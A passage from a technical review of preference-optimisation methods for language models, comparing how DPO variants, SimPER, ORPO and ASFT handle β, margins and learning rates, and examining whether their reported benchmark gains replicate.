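where r is the average log-probability per token. Multiplying both scores by β would leave q unchanged, so β drops out, and q always lies between −1 and 1. For the earlier example pair, with averages of −0.51 and −1.20, q is 0.40. The loss is

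$$\mathcal{L}_{\xi} = \text{LeakyReLU}(\xi - q)^2$$

LeakyReLU is a function that keeps positive numbers as they are and shrinks negative ones almost to zero. A pair with q below ξ therefore gets pushed towards ξ, and a pair already above it has almost no effect. (Without LeakyReLU, training would pull such pairs back down, and the LC win rate in one test fell from 57.5% to 21.7%.)

To set ξ, the user runs the untrained model once over the dataset, computes q for every pair and takes the t quantile of the results, where t is 95% for low-gap data and 99.9% for high-gap data. Small errors in t have little effect. On a low-gap dataset, the LC win rate was between 56.4% and 57.5% for t from 90% to 95%, and on a high-gap dataset it was between 32.4% and 33.2% for t from 97% to 99.9%. Putting a dataset in the wrong class has a much larger effect. With t at 99.9%, the model trained on the low-gap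 dataset began to repeat itself and scored 19.2%, below the 24.0% it had before training. Treating the high-gap dataset as low-gap lowered the win rate by four points.

The distribution of q does not tell the user which class applies. Fan and colleagues used two Llama-3 datasets, one from each class:

| Llama-3 dataset | 5th percentile of q | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | ξ used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
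| "High-gap" | −0.28 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| "Low-gap" | −0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The two distributions are almost the same, but their values of ξ are far apart. Choosing the class requires outside knowledge of whether a strong or a weak reward model ranked the responses. Fan and colleagues consider this easy to find out, and for a public dataset it often is. Their rule doesn't cover pairs that people ranked, or define when a reward model counts as weak. It carried over to one new task, writing database queries, where they deliberately built low-gap pairs. The 95% quantile gave ξ = 0.26 and an accuracy of 69.0%, compared with 68.7% for SimPO with its published settings.

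### What the user still supplies

The table lists each rule's inputs and the values that its designers or later users chose or searched. All six methods also need a learning rate.

| Method | What the rule sets | What the user supplies | Values in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | β for each batch | β₀, α, momentum of the running average, filter setting ρ, reference model | β₀ = 0.1, α from 0.4 to 1.0, ρ from 0 to 0.5 |
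| ε-DPO | β for each pair | β₀, ε, reference model | β₀ = 0.01, ε from 0.005 to 0.02 |
| LSC-DPO | β for each update | β₀, z*, η, τ_start, reference model | β₀ = 0.01, z* = 0.35 or 0.40, η = 0.1, τ_start from 0.40 to 0.45 |
| RMiPO | γ for each pair | β, γ_min, γ_max | 2.0, 0.3, 1.6 |
| IRPO | γ for each pair | β, a second model to train | three values of β |
| ξ-DPO | ξ once, before training | t, from the class of the data | 95% or 99.9% |

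None of them is tuning-free in the weak sense. The three methods that adjust β have two to four hyperparameters to set, where DPO has one, and RMiPO has three where SimPO has two. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* acknowledges that RMiPO's advantage is saving users a manual search for each new task "rather than reducing the number of tunable parameters", and that its rule cannot make up for a badly chosen β. Only ξ-DPO and IRPO have fewer hyperparameters than SimPO, but IRPO also requires the discriminator.

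The argument for methods that adjust their own hyperparameters is that their remaining inputs have defaults that work everywhere. RMiPO has the strongest evidence for this, since the same three values worked for four models. However, all four had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and most of the tests used one preference dataset.

LSC-DPO's target is more delicate. Qu and colleagues tried eight values of z* on two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B:

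| z* | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LC win rate | 4.3 | 14.7 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 21.1 | 20.7 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, LC win rate | 18.6 | 21.1 | 22.1 | 18.9 | 18.6 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 13.7 |

With a target of 0.20, which is too low, the Llama model scored below the 6.8% it had before preference training. Using Llama's best target for Qwen lowers Qwen's score by 3.2 points, which removes most of LSC-DPO's advantage over DPO (17.2%). Qu and colleagues had narrowed the target to between 0.35 and 0.45 on separate data, but the values behind their headline results are also the best of the eight on the benchmark, so those results are probably slightly too high.

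### Does the starting value still matter?

All three methods that adjust β need a β₀, and if their rules worked perfectly, any reasonable β₀ would do. Qu and colleagues tested this. They took Llama-3-8B after SFT and trained it on UltraFeedback for one epoch, in batches of 128 pairs and with a learning rate of 5e-7, changing only β₀. These are the LC win rates:

| Method | β₀ = 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | Fall from first to last |
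|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (β fixed at β₀) | 19.2 | 10.4 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 12.6 |
| β-DPO | 16.6 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| ε-DPO | 19.6 | 15.6 | 12.9 | 8.8 | 6.9 | 12.7 |
| LSC-DPO | 22.7 | 19.6 | 19.1 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 7.5 |

The standard error of each score is typically 1.0 to 1.2 points, so small differences between neighbouring cells mean little, but the large ones are clear. At β₀ = 0.80, DPO, β-DPO and ε-DPO all end within 0.2 points of the SFT model's 6.8%, so preference training had no measurable effect on this score. Scores don't fall much below that level, so a method that starts lower has less room to fall, which is the main reason β-DPO's score falls less than DPO's.

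The update rules explain much of the pattern. β-DPO multiplies β₀ by a factor that stays around 1, because $M_0$ follows the average gap. β can therefore shift from batch to batch but stays near β₀, and β-DPO's scores are within about three points of DPO's in every column. ε-DPO can move β further, but slowly. With ε = 0.01, lowering β from 0.80 to 0.01 would take about 440 of the roughly 500 updates in one epoch, even if every pair in every batch pushed β down. Starting from 0.05, it would take about 160 updates, and at that setting ε-DPO beats DPO by five points.

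LSC-DPO's rule uses β₀ only as the starting value of β, which then moves towards z*/Δ. The final learning signal is similar for every β₀, but a large β₀ makes the signal drop faster early in training, and the later correction doesn't fully make up for that.

Qu and colleagues tried to fix this by adding up the signal a run had lost early on relative to an anchor run, then raising the target signal for the remaining updates enough to make up the loss. The LC win rates for the four larger values of β₀ rose to between 19.7% and 21.5%, which cut their spread from 4.4 points to 1.8. However, the anchor was the run with β₀ = 0.01, the best in the table, and a user who already has that run has little reason to improve the others.

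The experiment is strong evidence that the choice of β₀ matters, but it covers one model, one dataset and only the methods that adjust β. It may also overstate the problem for most users, because recent DPO searches usually cover β from 0.01 to 0.1. Across that range, DPO loses 10.5 points, ε-DPO 6.7, β-DPO 5.8 and LSC-DPO 3.6. LSC-DPO scores as well with a β₀ of 0.10 as DPO does with 0.01. But every method did best at the lowest β₀ tested, so the best value may be even lower.

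Other settings can change the results considerably. For β-DPO with β₀ = 0.1, *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* reports an LC win rate of 23.5% on the same base model and dataset, more than twice the 10.8% in the table. The two papers' best results for plain DPO are close, at 18.2% and 19.2%. The 23.5% is the best result from a search over α, the filter setting and the learning rate, whereas Qu and colleagues kept the learning rate at 5e-7 while increasing β₀ eightyfold. Some of the poor performance they attribute to a bad β₀ may come from a learning rate that no longer suited it.

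## Does the learning rate take over the work of a removed hyperparameter?

Poor results from a badly chosen β can look just like poor results from a badly chosen learning rate, because both settings affect how far training moves the model. Kruzhilov worked out that β has two effects in DPO. It scales every update, and it determines when a pair counts as learned and stops contributing. Changing the learning rate scales the updates just as well, but it doesn't change the point at which a pair counts as learned. The effect of removing β from an objective therefore depends on whether tuning β had helped by scaling the updates or by setting that point.

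### The product of β and the learning rate

As before, let Δ be the lead of the chosen response over the rejected one, measured against the reference model. (Kruzhilov calls it the preference margin.) The DPO loss on one pair is −log σ(βΔ), which equals log(1 + exp(−βΔ)). Its derivative with respect to the lead is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\frac{e^{-\beta\Delta}}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

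At the start of training Δ is 0 and σ(0) is one half, so the derivative is −β/2. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the learning rate η, so the first step changes the weights by

$$\frac{\eta\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Delta$$

β and η appear here only as a product. A developer who halves β and doubles the learning rate gets exactly the same first step.

Kruzhilov checked this on Qwen3-4B, a chat model with 4 billion parameters, and HelpSteer3, a dataset of about 36,000 preference pairs. For β from 0.0005 to 0.01, the size of the initial gradient stayed proportional to β to within about 2%. SimPO, KTO and most other variants of DPO have the same factor of β in front of their gradients. In IPO, however, halving the hyperparameter doubles the initial gradient.

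After the first step, the two settings come apart. Take one run with β = 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.0005, and another with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001. The table gives ηβσ(−βΔ), the strength of the push on a pair, in millionths:

| Lead Δ | β = 0.02, η = 0.0005 | β = 0.01, η = 0.001 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
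| 200 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 6.6 |

With the smaller β, the lead must be twice as large before the push weakens by the same proportion, so training moves the model further from its starting point.

Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B with both pairs of settings on the UltraFeedback dataset, using four random seeds for each. These are the averages after six epochs:

| | β = 0.02, η = 0.0005 | β = 0.01, η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
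| DPO loss on held-out pairs | 0.522 | 0.521 |
| KL divergence per token | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| LC win rate | 62.4 | 48.6 |
| IFEval, strict accuracy per prompt | 79.8 | 78.2 |

The win rates come from a different judge, Qwen2.5-14B, so they are not comparable with ordinary AlpacaEval 2 scores. The gap between them is still very large for two runs that a developer could not tell apart by their loss. The DPO loss depends only on the product βΔ, so a run with half the β and twice the lead Δ has the same loss. In other pairs of runs with matched products, the KL divergences differed about tenfold on HelpSteer3 and six- to eightfold on a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model, again with nearly equal losses. In the Anthropic-HH pairs, the KL divergences differed two- to threefold, and the held-out losses differed by up to 0.03 before converging.

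Tuning β therefore takes a lot of work. Computing the loss on held-out pairs takes almost no work, but the loss can't be used to rank values of β, so a developer has to generate answers and have them judged, as with SimPO's γ.

The experiment fixed the product of β and the learning rate, and it shows that the two settings are not interchangeable. It does not establish that β = 0.01 is a bad choice, because a lower learning rate or fewer epochs might have brought the second run's win rate back up.

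*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* takes the opposite view, that β "serves merely as a scalar multiplier rescaling gradients". The paper accepts that β also changes the steepness of the logistic function, but claims that this does not change where training settles. A simple case contradicts that claim. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time. The DPO loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) = 0.73, where Δ is A's lead over B, so βΔ is about 1. The best lead is then about 10 if β is 0.1 and about 100 if β is 0.01, whatever the learning rate.

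### A dead zone, a peak and a decline

Kruzhilov's formula predicts that, under plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, a smaller β does not always let the model move further. This contradicts the usual view of β as a limit on the model's movement. The prediction also assumes that a pair stops mattering once the size of its derivative falls below a tolerance τ (unrelated to IPO's τ). The tolerance stands in for everything that ends progress in a real run, including batch sampling noise, learning rate decay and the limited number of steps.

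Setting βσ(−βΔ) equal to τ and solving for Δ gives the lead at which training stops:

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

The derivative is largest at the start, where its size is β/2. If β is 2τ or less, even that is within the tolerance, and the model never gets going. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, Δ* rises to a peak. To find the peak, write v for β/τ − 1 and set the derivative of Δ* with respect to β to zero, which gives

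$$\log v = 1 + \frac{1}{v}$$

The only solution is v ≈ 3.59, so the lead peaks at β ≈ 4.6τ. For larger β, the lead falls roughly as log(β/τ)/β, because each pair counts as learned sooner.

Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3 with 14 values of β and a learning rate of 0.0002. Ten of them are shown here:

| β | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0025 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.075 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
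| KL per token | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Mean lead | 16 | 28 | 122 | 152 | 152 | 120 | 75 | 45 | 22 | 12 |

As β increases, the KL divergence clearly rises and then falls. The model moved further at β = 0.002, where the divergence was 0.83 per token, than at β = 0.01, where it was 0.54. The values people normally use for DPO, from about 0.01 upwards, are all in the range where a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. Someone who searched only that range would have no reason to doubt the leash reading.

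The details of the theory are less well supported than the shape of the curve. Kruzhilov estimated τ at about 0.0006 from the peak's position in this same sweep, so the peak does not test the prediction. That estimate puts the edge of the dead zone at β = 0.0012, yet the run at 0.001, inside the zone, reached a higher KL divergence than the run at 0.02, so training there is slow but does not stop. The formula also predicts a lead of about 430 at β = 0.0025, nearly three times the measured mean. Kruzhilov treats the prediction as an upper limit for a single pair and fits the height of the curve separately.

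A limited number of steps would produce the same shape without any tolerance. To a first approximation, each step of gradient descent raises the lead by ηg²βσ(−βΔ), where g measures how strongly the lead responds to a change in the weights. Kruzhilov uses this equation to estimate how long training takes. If g is constant and H is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, adding up the steps gives

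$$\beta\Delta + e^{\beta\Delta} - 1 = g^2 H \beta^2$$

For small β the final lead grows in proportion to β. It peaks where βΔ = 2, at β = 2.9/(g√H), and then declines.

The two explanations differ in how strongly the peak depends on the learning rate. In Kruzhilov's version, τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a fourfold increase in the learning rate moves the peak to a quarter of its old β. In the other version, which assumes a limited number of steps and no tolerance, the same increase moves the peak only to half its old β. Kruzhilov's other sweep of the standard loss on this dataset, at a learning rate of 0.0005, covered three widely spaced values of β, too few to locate a peak. Both versions treat g as constant, although Kruzhilov's estimate of it rose from about 250 to 360 during the first epoch. Under either explanation, a β chosen at one learning rate may be wrong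 at another.

The peak marks where movement is greatest, which is not necessarily where the answers are best. In the UltraFeedback comparison, the run that moved further had a win rate 14 points lower than the other run.

### How Adam cancels the scale

All the runs described so far used plain gradient descent, mostly because it makes the coupling easy to see. Preference training normally uses Adam or its close variant AdamW. These are optimisers, which are rules for turning gradients into weight updates. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, $m$ of its gradient and $v$ of its squared gradient, and changes the weight by

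$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the loss by 10 makes $m$ ten times as large and $v$ a hundred times as large. The square root of $v$ is then ten times as large too, and the step stays the same. *Unit Scaling* proves a general form of this result for ε = 0, as *Unit Scaling* (2023) sets out in its treatment of Adam. When the ratio of $m$ to √$v$ is close to 1 in size, each weight simply moves by about η in the direction that reduces the loss, and Adam behaves much like a method that uses only the sign of the gradient, as *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) explains.

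The β in front of DPO's gradient is just such a multiplier. Writing the gradient as β times everything else, and using $m_h$ and $v_h$ for the running averages of everything else, Kruzhilov rearranged the step to

$$-\eta\,\frac{m_h}{\sqrt{v_h}+\epsilon/\beta}$$

β now appears only next to ε. As long as ε/β is much smaller than √$v_h$, β has no effect on the size of the step. Once ε/β is much larger, the step is again proportional to β, as in plain gradient descent. The changeover comes at β = ε/√$v_h$, where the step is half its full size.

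Kruzhilov used training logs to estimate this threshold at about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B at the start of training and 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ at the end. For Mamba-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, the estimate fell from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁹. These values are thousands of times smaller than any β in normal use, so most people who train with DPO never see the scale effect.

The effect did return when Kruzhilov made β extremely small. With AdamW and a learning rate of 5e-7, Qwen3-4B learned clearly at β = 0.001 but barely moved from its starting point at β = 10⁻⁶ or below. The threshold only partly explains this, because at β = 10⁻⁶ it implies early steps of about 60% of full size, which should still have moved the model. That estimate may be too high because it averages over all the trained weights in a way that favours those with large gradients, while ε shrinks the steps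 of the others much more.

The effect would return at a larger β if ε were larger or if the loss had very small gradients. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) describes the same problem in large models generally. It proposes replacing the division in Adam's update with an arctangent, which eliminates ε and makes the step independent of the gradient's scale again.

Adam's correction applies to the batch as a whole, so it does not change how much each example contributes to the batch's gradient. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) shows this with three synthetic data sources. Under a loss that gave more weight to sources with larger values, Adam reached the error target after about 10 steps on the source with the largest values and about 105 on the source with the smallest. Under a loss that removed this weighting, it reached the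 target on all three after about 10 steps.

DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−βΔ), which shrinks as the preferred response's lead Δ grows, and β controls how quickly. Adam doesn't remove this effect of β. If the weights of all pairs shrank at once, Adam could in principle compensate by scaling the gradients back up. But with its usual settings, it averages squared gradients over roughly the last thousand steps. One epoch of UltraFeedback at a batch size of 128 has only about 480 updates, so the larger early gradients would still be in the average.

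With Adam, halving β and doubling the learning rate doubles the first step instead of preserving it, so the advice that follows from plain gradient descent is wrong. Meng and colleagues, who trained with Adam, found different best learning rates for different objectives. Those differences must come from how each objective weights its pairs and how its gradient changes direction and size during training, because the overall scale of the loss cannot explain them.

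### Keeping β but separating it from the step size

Deleting β is one response to the coupling. Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β instead, so that β keeps its place inside the logistic function but no longer multiplies the gradient. Subtracting a constant then sets the loss to zero at the start of training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}\right)$$

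Kruzhilov calls this the centred-softplus loss, after softplus, the function log(1 + eˣ). Its derivative with respect to Δ is −σ(−βΔ), which is −1/2 at the start for every β. Since dividing by a positive number and subtracting a constant do not change which model has the lowest loss, the optimum is the same as DPO's. With the same kind of tolerance as before, training stops at a lead of

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\right)$$

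so halving β doubles the lead, with no dead zone and no peak. The leash reading is then correct at every β.

Plain gradient descent takes exactly the same steps on the new loss with learning rate βη as on the old one with learning rate η. Kruzhilov's experimental results are consistent with this. On UltraFeedback, the centred loss scored 63.4 at β = 0.02 and 49.4 at β = 0.01, against 62.4 and 48.6 for standard DPO with the corresponding learning rates. On HelpSteer3, over eight seeds, it scored 55.5 against 54.7, a difference well within the noise. Kruzhilov does not claim that the new loss trains better models than well-tuned DPO.

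Making the step size independent of β is supposed to make tuning easier, because it is then safer to search for the learning rate and β one at a time. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) followed the usual order, searching over learning rates with β fixed at 0.2 and then over β at the best learning rate. The second search picked 0.2 again, though by a modest margin. If the best learning rate depends on β, this order favours the β used to tune the learning rate and can miss a better combination.

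However, both centred runs on UltraFeedback used a learning rate of 1e-5, and the choice of β still made a difference of 14 points. Separating the two settings did not make β less important, so both still need tuning.

The centred loss also makes runs easier to tell apart. In a three-epoch comparison, the standard training losses for β = 0.01 and β = 0.02 overlapped, while the centred losses ended at −17.5 and −9.0, which would show a developer that the first run had gone much further. But β = 0.01 produced worse answers in the six-epoch runs, so choosing the β with the lower centred loss would have been a mistake.

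With Adam there is even less to gain, because it also cancels the change of scale from dividing the loss by β. Ordinary DPO with Adam already behaves much like the centred version, unless β is close to the threshold.

As β approaches 0, the centred loss becomes −Δ/2, a preference objective with no β. This loss pushes equally hard on every pair, however large the lead already is, so only the learning rate, its schedule and the length of training limit how far the model moves. In Kruzhilov's runs with Adam on HelpSteer3, this version was less stable than any with a positive β.

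### What this implies for SimPER

SimPER has no β, and Kruzhilov did not study it. What follows is inference from the two sets of formulas.

SimPER's loss could have had a constant in front, which its designers implicitly set to 1. With plain gradient descent, scaling the constant would have the same effect as scaling the learning rate, and with Adam, which Xiao and colleagues used, it would have no effect. The constant therefore needed no tuning of its own, so fixing it did not shift any tuning onto the learning rate.

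The learning rate cannot replace the exponent on each average token probability. The exponent changes how hard training pushes the chosen response relative to the rejected one, while the learning rate scales both pushes equally. If an exponent of 1 is wrong for some model or dataset, searching over learning rates will find the best result at that exponent, but not the best result overall.

SimPER also lacks DPO's rule for when a pair counts as learned, because its push on a chosen response does not depend on that response's lead over the rejected one. The push fades only when the model gives every token in the response a probability close to 1, which rarely happens with ordinary chat answers. SimPER resembles the β = 0 limit of the centred loss in this respect, although SimPER's loss is bounded below.

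Without β, how far the model moves depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of steps. Under Adam, each weight moves by at most roughly the learning rate per step. One epoch of UltraFeedback takes about 480 steps, and with the warm-up and decay that Xiao and colleagues used, the average learning rate is half the peak. Each weight can therefore move by at most about 0.00024 in total at a peak learning rate of 1e-6, and about 0.00007 at 3e-7, the highest and lowest rates they tried. The same limit applies to DPO, but DPO also has β to restrain the model. Searching over learning rates for SimPER therefore also means searching over how far the model is allowed to move.

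If this is right, SimPER should be more sensitive to the learning rate and the number of epochs than a well-tuned DPO or SimPO. Xiao and colleagues searched four learning rates but reported only the best results, so the prediction remains untested. No published experiment appears to vary SimPER's exponent, either alone or together with the learning rate.

The nearest test concerns two other objectives, ORPO and ASFT, whose original versions have no β. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, added one. ASFT is a particularly close relative of SimPER. Without its SFT term, and with p again standing for the average token probability, its loss is

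$$-\log p(y_w) - \log\big(1 - p(y_l)\big)$$

Removing the two logarithms gives SimPER's loss, apart from a constant. Both objectives are built from the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Gorbatovski and colleagues multiplied the log-odds by β, so that β = 1 gives the original objectives. They then tried at least six values of β, each with four learning rates, on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

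Adding β improved both objectives over their best runs at β = 1, and Gorbatovski and colleagues call it essential to the objectives' full performance. If tuning the learning rate could fully replace tuning β, the best run at β = 1 should have matched the best run at any other value. Some of the improvement may be luck, since the best of 24 or more runs will tend to beat the best of four even if β has no effect. β also enters ASFT through a logistic function that SimPER does not have, so the result may not apply to SimPER. Still, this is the best available evidence that a learning rate search cannot fully compensate for a missing β. A direct test for SimPER would train it at several exponents, search the learning rate separately for each, and compare the best results on new random seeds.

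## Do objectives with fewer hyperparameters hold up when other researchers test them?

The case for SimPER rests more on its benchmark scores than on its theory. Xiao and colleagues compared it with DPO, SimPO and four other objectives on AlpacaEval 2, using four models. SimPER had the highest LC win rate on all four, beating SimPO by 0.9 to 5.7 points. Jang and colleagues later repeated the comparison on three of those models, using SimPER as a baseline for their own method, IRPO. SimPER scored below both DPO and SimPO on all three.

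The table gives LC win rates. "Original" marks the scores from Xiao and colleagues, and "re-run" marks those from Jang and colleagues.

| Model | Paper | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO | SimPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | original | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Base | re-run | 7.5 | 15.1 | 21.8 | 13.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | original | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 37.8 |
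| Mistral-7B-Instruct | re-run | 18.0 | 25.4 | 32.8 | 24.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | original | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | re-run | 22.9 | 39.0 | 43.5 | 37.2 |

In the re-runs, SimPER trails DPO by 0.9 to 1.9 points, which is close to the margin of error, since the raw win rates have standard errors of 0.9 to 1.5 points. It trails SimPO by 6.3 to 8.6 points, well outside that margin.

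SimPER does better on some other measures. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, its raw win rate is 26.8%, against 22.7% for DPO, but its answers are 46% longer on average, and the lead disappears after correcting for length. Jang and colleagues also ran Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts. With length control, SimPER beats DPO there on both Mistral models (11.3 to 8.7 and 21.5 to 19.0) and narrowly beats SimPO on one of them. Without length control, it trails DPO on every model. In these re-runs, SimPER looks roughly as good as DPO, or slightly worse, which is still respectable for an objective that leaves only the learning rate to tune.

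### Why the scores differ

Between the two papers, SimPER's LC win rates on these three models fell by 9.2, 13.3 and 11.3 points, while those of the six objectives it was compared with differed by at most 2.1 points. Some variation is unavoidable. Before preference training, the two Instruct models were the same public releases in both papers, but their scores still differed by 0.9 and 3.1 points, which can only come from generating and judging the answers again.

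The documented settings do not explain SimPER's lower score. Both groups searched the same four learning rates, used batches of 128 pairs and generated answers at the same temperatures (the setting for how random the output is). Both also followed Meng and colleagues in choosing preference data and scored the answers with AlpacaEval 2. Jang and colleagues give the correct SimPER loss in their appendix. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct again on pairs that a different reward model had ranked, SimPER's score rose to 41.8%, still well short of the original 48.5%.

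The remaining possible explanations are the software, the choice among the four learning rates, and luck. Xiao and colleagues used a different public code base from Jang and colleagues, and code bases can differ in details like prompt formatting and numerical precision. Neither paper reports SimPER's score at each learning rate or repeats a run with a new random seed. Luck alone is unlikely to explain three large drops in a row.

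An implementation error in either paper would not be evidence for or against SimPER. But if both implementations are correct, small differences in set-up change SimPER's score by about ten points and the other objectives' scores by about two. That would be strong evidence against the claim that SimPER is more robust. It would also fit the prediction, based on SimPER's gradient, that SimPER depends more than DPO on the learning rate and the number of steps.

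Both groups had a reason to want their result. Jang and colleagues promote IRPO as strong for its number of hyperparameters, and SimPER is the only baseline in their table with fewer, so a weak result for SimPER helped their case. But they also published LC win rates at which SimPO beats both versions of IRPO in three of four set-ups, so they did not hide every unwelcome result. Both papers contain what look like copying errors. In the leaderboard table by Xiao and colleagues, DPO and SimPO have identical scores on four benchmarks for Mistral-7B-Instruct. In the re-run table by Jang and colleagues, the baselines RRHF and SLiC-HF have the same AlpacaEval 2 scores and average answer length on one dataset. These apparent errors don't involve SimPER, but they are a reason to trust both tables a little less.

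### Baselines copied from paper to paper

*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* reports results in SimPER's favour, but they repeat the SimPER paper's own evidence and so are not a second replication. Its main table gives SimPER 22.4%, 37.8% and 48.5% on the three models, and eight rows of that table match the original SimPER table in all 96 numbers. Independent training runs could not produce this match, given that even a public model's score changed by 3.1 points when another group evaluated it. The paper describes extensive tuning of every baseline, but these eight rows must come from the SimPER paper, with which it shares an author, Shangsong Liang.

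SimPER's own baselines also appear to come from earlier work. Xiao and colleagues write that they tuned each baseline thoroughly, yet their SimPO scores on the two Mistral models, 21.5% and 32.1%, exactly match those Meng and colleagues had published. Reusing another group's carefully tuned baseline saves a lot of computing, but any difference between the two groups' training or evaluation then looks like a difference between the objectives.

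The tests of RMiPO, the adaptive-margin method in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, give a rough idea of how large that effect could be. With its margin confined to a narrow range, RMiPO is almost the same as SimPO, yet it scored about three to five points above the inherited SimPO figures. If the SimPER paper used the same training and evaluation set-up, which is plausible given the shared author and code base, SimPO would have scored about 36.9% on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 47.5% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. SimPER's lead over SimPO would then shrink from 5.7 points on Mistral and 3.8 on Llama to about one point on each. This estimate is inferred from the similarity between RMiPO and SimPO, and the effect would explain only about four points of SimPER's fall in the re-runs.

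The same paper also reports leaderboard scores that differ from the originals, so they seem to come from a new evaluation. Averaged over six benchmarks, SimPER is within about 0.1 points of SimPO on both Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On IFEval, Xiao and colleagues had SimPER ahead of DPO by 17 points on the Mistral model and 1.5 on the Llama model, but in the new scores DPO is ahead by 4.7 and 1.7.

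### Taking a hyperparameter out of ORPO and ASFT

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a more controlled test that did not include SimPER. They used one protocol to train models with eight objectives, including ORPO and ASFT with and without the added β.

In their original form, both objectives combine SFT and preference training in one stage. The loss is the SFT loss on the chosen response plus λ times a preference term, so there is an objective hyperparameter, but it is λ and not β. ORPO's preference term compares the log-odds of the two responses:

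$$-\log\sigma\big(\text{log-odds}(y_w) - \text{log-odds}(y_l)\big)$$

ASFT's preference term treats the two responses separately. Its first part, −log p(y_w), is already an SFT loss, so Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected that the extra SFT term was redundant. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, with UltraFeedback as the only dataset. These are the LC win rates:

| Starting model | Loss | ORPO | ASFT |
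|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SFT term and preference term (original) | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| SFT model | SFT term and preference term | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| SFT model | preference term only | 24.1 | 16.4 |

The best version of ORPO runs SFT as a separate stage and then trains on the preference term alone. Dropping the SFT term also removes λ, so the remaining objective is tuning-free in the weak sense. This version does about as well as DPO, which scored 23.4% from the same SFT model, although DPO was ahead on raw win rate and Arena-Hard. ORPO's score rose by more than nine points because SFT was moved to its own stage, not because there was one fewer hyperparameter to search over.

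### Putting a β back

To measure the effect of β, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared each objective's best run at β = 1, the tuning-free version, with its best run at any β. One task was summarising Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where GPT-4o compared 500 of the model's summaries with reference summaries. The other was AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on UltraChat, a large set of example conversations. The β = 1 scores below are calculated from the published gains.

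| Task and objective | SFT model | β = 1 | Best β | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ORPO | 35.6 | 83.2 | 90.2 | 7.0 |
| Summaries, ASFT | 35.6 | 43.8 | 87.2 | 43.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 LC, ORPO | 10.27 | 24.79 | 28.25 | 3.46 |
| AlpacaEval 2 LC, ASFT | 10.27 | 12.55 | 20.82 | 8.27 |

Without β, ASFT improved the SFT model only slightly on either task, even at the best learning rate. With β, it nearly caught up with the other objectives on summaries. On AlpacaEval 2, its three best runs averaged 20.3%, so the gain did not depend on a single lucky run.

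ORPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 is much less secure. Its three best runs averaged 25.67% and the best scored 28.25%, so the other two averaged 24.4%. The best run at β = 1 scored 24.79%, so only one setting in the whole search can have beaten it. Part of the gain may therefore be luck.

Even so, the best β was below 1 in every test. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned ORPO and ASFT on six combinations of model and task, including mathematics with two Qwen models, and the best value ranged from 0.001 to 0.7 for ORPO and from 0.001 to 0.5 for ASFT.

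The gradient may explain why a smaller β helps ASFT. The table shows how many times harder training pushes on the chosen response than on the rejected one, measured by the coefficients on their average log-probabilities. Here, the chosen response has an average token probability of 0.6.

| Average token probability of rejected response | ASFT, β = 1 | ASFT, β = 0.1 | SimPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
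| 0.01 | 99 | 3.1 | 60 |

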